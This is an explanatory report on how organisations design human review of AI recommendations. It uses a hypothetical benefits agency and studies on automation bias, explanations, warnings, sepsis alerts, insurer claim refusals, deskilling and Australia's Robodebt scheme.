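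Giving staff a little control just to make them accept the system makes sense only if its advice is better than what they would do without it. At the benefits agency, 53 percent of the vendor's flags are false, so an officer is right to distrust them. If she became more comfortable with the system and overturned fewer flags, the agency would probably lose money.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes judges who responded to a tool for predicting reoffending by not using it. A log would still record agreement when such a judge happened to reach the recommended decision, and an override when she did not. If the agency's officers never open the AI's recommendations, their override rate measures only how often their independent judgments differ from the AI's.

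### When people should have wide discretion

Staff should have more freedom to override when they can learn something that isn't in the model's data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two examples: errors in the data and unusual facts about a case. An officer can discover either by phoning the claimant. She may learn, for instance, that the claimant has just left hospital and could not send their payslips. An officer who sees only the payslip the AI has already read can add much less, unless the AI misread it.

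Extra information helps only if people know how much weight to give it. The weaker bail judges had the same reports as the better ones but gave weight to the wrong facts. Feedback could correct that, but the people in these studies often got little of it. The recruiters who overruled the hiring test were unlikely to manage the workers they had hired, so they may rarely have seen who left early. When a defendant released on bail commits another crime, a different judge usually handles the new case.

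Seeing some results is not enough either. The physicians in the drug experiment saw every patient's result, but they had gone against the AI's labels too rarely to notice that the labels were meaningless. The agency's officers would have a similar problem if they heard only about successful appeals, because they would learn about some of the valid claims they had stopped but none of the improper ones they had paid. The agency would have to investigate a sample of both the flags officers upheld and those they overturned, and tell each officer how her own decisions turned out.

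Angelova and colleagues argue that no single rule for overrides will suit everyone, since a rule that restrains the weaker judges also stops the better ones from making helpful overrides. An institution could instead give people with a good record more freedom to override. This would be fairer than relying on seniority, which did not predict which judges did well, but a record takes time to establish.

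Suppose 20 officers share the agency's 1,700 flags. Each reviews 85 a year, of which about 45 are false. An officer who catches 60 percent of false flags on average might, by chance, catch anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent in a given year. Even if the agency investigated every flag, it would need several years of results to distinguish an officer who catches 65 percent from one who catches 55, though one year of that would be enough to tell an attentive officer from one who overturned flags at random.

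## Designing the review step

The way the benefits agency sets up the review affects how many wrong flags its officers catch. The agency can choose when officers see the AI's answer, what else they see with it, how to train them and how much time to give them. Each choice has a drawback, usually that it takes more of the officers' time.

### Judging before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* is a step that makes people think for themselves, such as recording a judgment before seeing the AI's. Hospitals used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before they adopted AI.

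In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

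When the AI was wrong, workers with one of these forcing steps followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who saw everything immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. Workers without any AI were right 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

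Across all the meals, though, accuracy was almost the same, at 57 percent with forcing and 56 percent without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, forcing must have lowered workers' accuracy by about five points on the meals it got right. If these effects carried over to a system that is right 90 percent of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by two or three points. Forcing is better suited to the agency's flags, because more than half of them are wrong.

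Workers found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an agency that chose a design by surveying staff might well pick the wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. That was true for choosing the best replacement, but both groups improved at identifying the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, with gains of 21 points for people who enjoy effortful thinking and 17 for the others.

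*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help, and told them that the AI had scored 96 percent in validation. They had actually set its accuracy at 90 percent for the first ten sounds, then 60, 50 and finally zero. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction. Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first.

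Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants followed the AI 42 percent of the time. In that block, those who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups' results diverged significantly over the four blocks, but each group had 24 people, and their scores in the last block varied widely. The gap in the last block is therefore better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

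The participants who judged first listened as well as ever, as their steady accuracy before seeing the recommendation showed. But their confidence fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Afterwards, only 12.5 percent of all participants volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5 percent said so when asked directly about changes.

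Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Thirty-eight percent of participants were still students, and every participant worked in a quiet room without a patient or any other clinical information. The AI deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, so the order itself may have affected the results. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and clinicians are often tired or rushed, which would probably make errors harder to catch.

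The two experiments may conflict because people could check the AI's answer in one but not in the other. A worker who disagreed with the AI about a meal could look at the picture again and see that the AI's list of ingredients left out, say, the rice, while physicians who disagreed about a heart sound could only replay the same recording and decide whether to trust the AI or their own ear. This explanation fits a third result. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, a forecast that nobody can check by looking again. But the experiments also differed in their participants and in how often the AI was wrong, so the explanation remains a guess.

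People who judge a case before seeing the AI's output do not always re-examine it afterward either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with an AI's output. They sometimes changed a classification because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

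Judging first also takes time, because people decide twice. Five extra minutes on each of the agency's 1,700 flags would add about 140 hours a year. The 30-second wait would add only 14, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing steps. But they told workers during the wait that the AI was processing the image, and officers who wait 85 times a year might start reading their email instead. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested such steps in single sessions, so nobody knows how well their effects last.

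### What counts as successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: people with AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people without AI. In the first block of their experiment, participants scored 81 percent and the AI scored 90 percent, so they failed the first standard. In the later blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than people judging unaided.

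Beating the AI means little when the AI is bad (in the last block, disagreeing with it once was enough), as does matching unaided people when the AI is much better than they are. The agency's inattentive reviewers meet the first standard but fail the second. Errors do less harm with them than if the agency acted on every flag, but far more than with staff who have no AI. An agency that wants to justify both the system and its reviewers should require the reviewers to meet both standards.

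### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence figure is meant to direct reviewers to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong, and it takes almost no time to read. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had online workers judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answer questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 percent right, the AI alone got 84 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89 percent. In the other two tasks, people working with the AI also did better than either did alone, a result that most experiments do not find.

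The confidence figures were informative, since seven of the AI's eight errors on the 50 beer reviews were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. But every worker who saw the AI's answers also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from showing the confidence figures.

Other evidence on confidence scores is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a confidence score helped people adjust their trust in a housing model. In the meal experiment, a confidence score made no significant difference when workers already had an explanation. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* reports that the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of confidence scores either.

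The confidence figure can help only if it is low when the AI is wrong, and in the example of the seasonal workers it was not. Reviewers also need a way to do better than the AI once they doubt it. Bansal and colleagues showed participants arguments for the two leading answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

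### Explanations

An explanation meant to help a reviewer see where the AI went wrong may instead just make its answer more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues found mostly this persuasive effect when they highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's judgment of a review, or gave a short argument for its answer to a law-school question. Workers were no more accurate with these explanations than with the confidence figure alone. On the beer reviews, for example, they got 88 percent right with highlights and 89 percent without. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

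Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a clearer benefit. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare diagnosis. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30 percent of the time if they saw the reasoning and between 63 and 80 percent of the time if they saw the list, perhaps because a list of five looks complete.

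Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists detect errors. It does seem to have helped more than the list, but radiologists who saw only the diagnosis followed wrong ones just as rarely, between 25 and 31 percent of the time. The reasoning's advantage over the bare diagnosis came partly from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 percent of cases) than when it did not (75 percent). The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this, but it made no significant difference when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

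A third experiment seems to show that explanations do harm. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 members of the public whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI was right half the time. Half of the participants saw how much each feature of the car had influenced its answer. People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. People who trusted it more, or held it more responsible, switched more often from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Apart from these two attitudes, finding the AI more transparent was associated with fewer such switches, but this association was smaller, so the net association was with more of them.

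However, the researchers randomized only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire, and people inclined to defer to an AI may also rate it as transparent. The correlation between seeing an explanation and switching wrongly was 0.105, which could be chance among 200 people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that adding an explanation causes harm, but it suggests that feeling well informed about an AI does little to protect people from its mistakes.

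The October 2026 meta-analysis points the other way, linking explanations to larger gains over people alone, though Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with synergy. Explanations could produce this gain by persuading people to accept more of the AI's advice. If the AI is more accurate than they are, accepting more of its advice will tend to improve their results, even if they also follow more of its mistakes.

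Much of this disagreement makes sense if explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people followed wrong answers. On harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, explanations led people to follow fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance further, as did a bigger reward for being right.

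The highlights on beer reviews saved workers little effort, because they could read and judge a whole review in about 17 seconds. Checking an argument about a law-school question can take as much thought as answering the question, and only 2 percent of those workers said they had used the explanations to check the AI. Someone who learns that mileage lowered the AI's estimate of a car's price still doesn't know what the car is worth. A radiologist can compare each step of the AI's reasoning with the scan, which may be why that format did well, although Spitzer and colleagues did not measure how much effort it saved.

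Another test of partial explanations fits the same pattern. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected mistakes in short texts. They relied less on wrong suggestions when they were given part of the explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution worked better still. Someone who sees a complete path can add up its length.

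For the agency, a useful explanation would be "€640 from a second employer in March", with a link to the payslip. An officer can check that in a minute, whereas "Income pattern contributed 32 percent of the score" gives her no fact to check. Length matters less. Even the radiologists' reasoning was only about 125 words longer than the bare diagnosis, and reading that many extra words on every flag would take the agency's officers about 15 hours a year.

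Explanations can also lead people to reject advice for poor reasons. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of facts relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. An officer who sees "nationality" in an explanation has good reason to report it, but she still has to check the payslip to see whether this claim is valid.

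### Warnings on particular cases

A warning tells reviewers which recommendations deserve the most suspicion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

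The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points each. The overall gain is about half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, which used an older model. Physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped.

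Deliberate errors are probably the easiest kind for other models to catch. If a researcher changes a correct recommendation into a wrong one, three models that can solve the case will disagree with it. But a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own may come from a gap or a misleading pattern in its training data, and the other models may have learned to make the same mistake. All three would then approve the wrong answer, and the physician would see a green light. Vaccaro and colleagues raise this problem about their own AI agents, noting that models from different families may still make similar errors.

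A green light on a wrong recommendation could do more harm than no light at all. In the earlier example, officers followed 600 of the AI's 1,000 wrong recommendations. Suppose that with traffic lights they follow 30 percent of the wrong recommendations marked red and 90 percent of those marked green. If the lights mark 700 of the errors red, officers follow 210 of them and 270 of the other 300, or 480 in total. If the lights mark only 400 red, officers follow 660, which is worse than before. On these assumptions, the lights must mark more than half of the AI's errors red to be worth having, even before counting the right recommendations that officers reject because of a false red light.

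An officer who stops checking because the light is green makes an omission error by relying too much on the traffic light, as she might on the AI itself. The agency should therefore measure how many of its own AI's real errors the warnings miss, and tell officers the figure. It could also show only the red lights, although the absence of a warning can reassure people too, as it seems to have reassured Skitka's students. The warnings take a moment to read, but officers lose more time to false red lights, which send them looking for mistakes that aren't there.

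### Training

Training people to recognize when to doubt the AI has had modest results. Students in Skitka's study who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong directives but did not make fewer omission errors. The registration of the warning trial required every participant to have at least ten hours of training on language models, and warnings still improved their scores. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which steps taken while deciding improved accuracy more than education beforehand did.

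People might learn more from practice with feedback than from a lecture, because they can see where the system fails. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with an exercise using a chatbot. But people can draw the wrong lesson from feedback. Bansal and colleagues told workers after each answer whether it was right. One worker stopped taking the AI's advice after two wrong answers, while another got several reviews wrong without the AI's help and then followed it every time.

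A 20-hour course for the agency's 20 officers would take 400 hours, nearly as long as spending an extra 15 minutes on every flag. A shorter session using the agency's own past errors would probably be a better use of time. If officers learn that the AI often misreads seasonal income, for example, they will know to open the payslips in cases that involve it.

### Time for each case

These measures work only if officers have time to look at the evidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a review that found automation bias was especially strong under time pressure, in ambiguous cases, and where the screen encourages people to accept the advice without checking or justifying it. The countdown experiment with pathologists was less conclusive.

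Reviewers are also poor judges of how much time they need. The same article describes an experiment in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. If officers tell their manager that reviews have become easier with the AI, she shouldn't conclude that they can safely handle more.

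The agency's own figures suggest that it can afford to give reviewers plenty of time. Attentive reviewers save it about €1,360 more per flag than inattentive ones. If an officer's time costs €50 an hour, a half-hour review costs €25, and reviewing all 1,700 flags would take 850 hours and cost €42,500.

Extra time alone won't make officers attentive. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people followed fewer of an AI's wrong answers when they were paid more for accuracy. If a manager counts only closed cases, an officer gains nothing from opening a payslip, even when she has time to read it.

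### A specification for the benefits agency

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that someone must be assigned to oversee the AI, and that this person needs enough understanding to see when to intervene and the power to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. They also distinguish between correcting single outputs, monitoring the whole system, and enforcing legal duties, which may need different people.

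An officer who receives only flagged claims knows the AI's conclusion about each one before she judges it. Making flagged claims only half of her queue would require adding 1,700 unflagged ones, which would double the work. The agency can instead add a few hundred and hide the AI's reasons until the officer has recorded her findings. She will still suspect that most claims in the queue were flagged, but she won't know which payslip triggered the flag.

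| Part of the review | What the agency specifies |
|---|---|
| Before the AI's reasons appear | The officer sees the claim and its documents, then records "pay", "stop" or "unsure" and the fact that decided it |
| After they appear | She sees the record that caused the flag, with a link to it, and how often flags of that kind have been right |
| Warnings | A red light appears if a separate check disagrees with the flag, next to the share of real errors that the check misses |
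| Authority | She can pay the claim, stop it or contact the claimant, and needs no more permission or paperwork to reject a flag than to uphold it |
| Changing her mind | If she switches to the AI's answer, she names the document that persuaded her |
| Time | Half an hour on average, with no daily quota and no target for overrides |
| A claim she cannot settle | A senior officer with time to investigate decides it within two working days |
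| A suspected fault in the system | A named manager reads every report and can switch off a type of flag the same day |
| A fault that nobody fixes | A compliance officer outside the team can suspend the system |

Some of these rules have better support than others. The equal-paperwork rule follows from an experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people let more errors through when each correction required extra typing. Matschak and colleagues recommend making people justify a switch to the AI's answer, but they did not test this. Having officers judge first may not improve their decisions, but it is still worth the 140 hours as long as the agency uses the recorded judgments to measure how often the AI changes officers' minds for the worse.

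Difficult claims and system faults need separate routes because each officer sees too few cases to recognise most faults. If a fault affects one flag in 20, an officer who handles 85 flags a year would see it about four times, months apart, and would probably take each one for an isolated mistake. The manager who reads all 20 officers' reports could see it up to 85 times a year.

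## How work, skill and responsibility change

The benefits agency's plan for reviewing flags assumes that officers will use the system once they have it. But staff may stop using a new tool, or fall so far behind its output that they click through it without properly checking it. Over time, their skills may change, and so may who in the organisation makes the decisions in practice.

### When staff stop using the tool

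*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI stethoscope in British general practice. The doctor holds it to the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms then check the recordings for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 96 practices, with about 702,000 patients, to receive the device and training, and another 109 to carry on as usual.

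After 12 months, the practices with the device had not diagnosed more heart failure. Their rate was 6 percent lower, with a plausible range from 14 percent lower to 2 percent higher, so the trial rules out all but a very small improvement. They also did no better at diagnosing the disease before it led to a hospital admission.

The most likely explanation is that doctors hardly used the device. They examined 12,725 patients with it, fewer than 2 percent of those registered and fewer than three a week in the average practice. After 12 months, 70 percent of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Use was also uneven. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that five practices made 34 percent of all the recordings.

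One of the trial's leaders, quoted by Medcalf in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, blamed the disuse on the extra steps and a poor connection to the practices' record systems. Pillay adds that doctors had to enter the results by hand, and that they thought a link to patient records would increase use more than paying them would. This disuse has little to do with algorithm aversion, because a doctor who trusts the device's results may still lack the time to use it.

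Doctors diagnosed heart failure 2.33 times as often in patients they examined with the device as in similar patients they examined without it. The technology may work and only the rollout may have failed, but the researchers did not randomise this comparison. The trial's protocol let doctors decide when to use the device, and they would naturally use it when they already suspected a heart problem. Matching patients on their records can't fully correct for this, because a record may not show that someone was out of breath walking in from the waiting room. Two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure also turned out not to have it.

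Pillay contrasts the trial with EAGLE, an American trial in which an AI read heart tracings and put its alert straight into the patient's record. Nearly all the clinicians used it, and detection rose. The two trials differ in too many ways for a reliable comparison, but it is plausible that people use advice more when getting it takes no effort. Before concluding whether the system helps, the benefits agency should count how often each officer opens the AI's reasons in the first months.

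### When most alerts are false

Staff don't have to remember to consult a model that sends alerts automatically, but somebody has to deal with each alert. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the outside study of Epic's model mentioned earlier, covered 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 7 percent of them. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures that matter most to a nurse: at the usual alert setting, the model caught 33 percent of cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were right.

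In 1,000 stays, about 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag 23 of them, miss 47, and flag more than 150 patients who did not have it. Staff would see about eight flagged patients for each real case among them and would still have to find two-thirds of all cases themselves.

Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some alerts may have given them no new information.

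In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With both versions set to catch 60 percent of cases, staff would have had to assess four to eight flagged patients per real case with the new version and about seven to 14 with the first.

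That is an improvement, but the figure counts each patient once. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can raise repeated alerts for the same patient. If an alert counts as right only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would face 21 to 35 alerts per real case. At five minutes each, those alerts would take about two to three hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found the same gap elsewhere. There, 14.5 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4 percent of individual alerts were right. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

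The same score also meant different things in different hospitals. To catch 60 percent of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, describes a study of a different system, TREWS. In that study, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. The study did not randomise response times, so patients whose alerts were confirmed later may have differed in other ways. In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first version.

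### How many seconds a signature takes

Staff who cannot keep up with a system's output may end up approving it unread. Cigna's PxDx system picks out claims for tests and treatments that are not on the company's list of those it accepts for a particular illness. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", and according to ProPublica the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

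In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that the process speeds up approvals. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Part of this argument can be settled by arithmetic, without knowing exactly how long doctors spent on the average claim. The time available per case is the number of staff multiplied by the hours each has, divided by the number of cases. ProPublica saw a company spreadsheet in which one doctor had refused 121,000 claims in two months, or about 320 hours of full-time work. If the spreadsheet is right, that doctor could have spent at most 9.5 seconds on each claim, even while doing nothing else. To give five minutes to each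 of the 300,000 claims it refused in those two months, Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors working on them full-time.

No court has yet decided whether such a quick review is unlawful. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claim for benefits under their plans, along with half of the named plaintiffs. He let the others argue that Cigna had breached its duty to members and broken California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

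In a similar lawsuit in Minnesota, the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of using a tool called nH Predict to refuse care to older patients after they leave hospital. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, told Becker's, a health-industry publication, that the tool is not used to make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The parties were still collecting evidence in September, when the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

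Social media posts about that case often say the tool has a 90 percent error rate, as Potter (2026) notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The plaintiffs took the figure from refusals that patients had appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the other refusals. It does suggest that many mistakes could go uncorrected if few people appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would stand without further review.

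The benefits agency can make this calculation before it cuts any jobs. Suppose each officer has 500 hours a year left to review claims after interviews, letters and appeals. The agency has promised half an hour for each of the 1,700 flags, which takes 850 hours. The remaining time goes to the 8,300 claims without a flag.

| Officers | Hours for review | Left after the flags | Time per unflagged claim |
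|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 9,150 | 66 minutes |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,150 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 1,000 | 150 | 1 minute |

With two officers, it would be more honest for the agency to pay the unflagged claims automatically and have the officers check a sample of them properly than to keep saying that a person considers every claim. If the vendor then made the system more sensitive and the number of flags doubled, even the flagged claims would get less than 18 minutes each.

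### Whether people lose the skill

People who rely on an AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The plausible range for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

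A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen might well search less actively without it. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so the patients, the season or something else at the centres may also have changed. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill and treats the result as an early signal.

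A later Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

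| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from the first phase to the last. The researchers had hoped the doctors would learn something lasting from the AI, but they had not, and they had not lost skill either.

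This weakens the Polish finding but doesn't overturn it. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are still compatible with a fall of up to about five points. The Norwegian trial also used a different measure, polyps of 5 millimetres or more, which would not show whether doctors had started to miss very small adenomas. Inexperienced doctors normally improve with practice, and those in the trial had well over a year of it between the first phase and the last. Their flat result could in principle hide a loss that cancelled out the gain, although the analysis tried to adjust for time. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group that went without AI throughout.

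On present evidence, a hospital has reason to measure how well its staff perform without AI, but it has no good reason to refuse a useful tool for fear that they will lose skill. The benefits agency could get a rough measure with little extra work, because its officers record their own finding before they see the AI's reasons. If audits show those first findings getting worse from year to year, the agency should worry, especially about new recruits, who never decided claims without the system and have no earlier skill to fall back on.

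### From case officers to the people who set the rules

In their 2002 article *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed public agencies. In a *street-level* bureaucracy, officers meet the people they decide about and have considerable freedom in applying the rules. In a *screen-level* bureaucracy, officers still handle cases, but they fill in fields on a screen and the software largely determines what they can do. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, the software decides, and the remaining staff build and manage the system or answer questions from the public. Their examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

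Discretion moves from officers to the people who turn a law into software, who have to decide what counts as income or when two people form a household. Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in this, since the software treats identical cases identically and reduces the influence of an officer's prejudices. But it handles unusual cases badly, and choices that amount to policy may never come before a parliament.

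Cigna's list shows how much one such choice can do. In 2014 its officials considered adding a test for nerve damage, which the company had until then paid for without review. According to an internal presentation obtained by ProPublica, they expected the change to produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added the test. The expected saving was about $135 per refusal, while former executives said that the usual process, involving a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal. On those figures, the change saved money only because nobody would examine the claims. The doctors who later signed the refusals had no part in the choice.

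At the benefits agency, 20 officers working without AI wrongly stop 270 valid claims a year, or about 13 or 14 each. If they simply followed the flags from the vendor's system, they would wrongly stop 900. The person who set the system's cutoff, who would probably never meet a claimant, would then be responsible for as many wrongly stopped claims as 67 officers working without AI.

The shift is not inevitable, though. Kentucky's judges kept setting money bail against the recommendations, the screeners in Allegheny County caught many of the scores that were too low, and most of the British practices stopped using the stethoscope. Front-line workers seem to keep their discretion when they have information of their own and can easily depart from the system. They lose it when the system produces more decisions than they can examine, or when their employer removes them from the process.

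### What Robodebt took away

Australia's government did the latter with a scheme the public came to call Robodebt. It only compared two databases and divided one number by another, without any machine learning.

The welfare department compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income that people had declared while on benefits. Before the scheme, an officer would look into a mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips. From 2016 the system sent the person a request to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system calculated a debt by dividing their annual income by 26 and treating the result as their income for every fortnight.

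Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six months, correctly declaring no income. The system would average the earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. It would then flag A$1,000 as concealed income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and demand most of the benefits back. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings all year, but they are the least likely to claim benefits during it.

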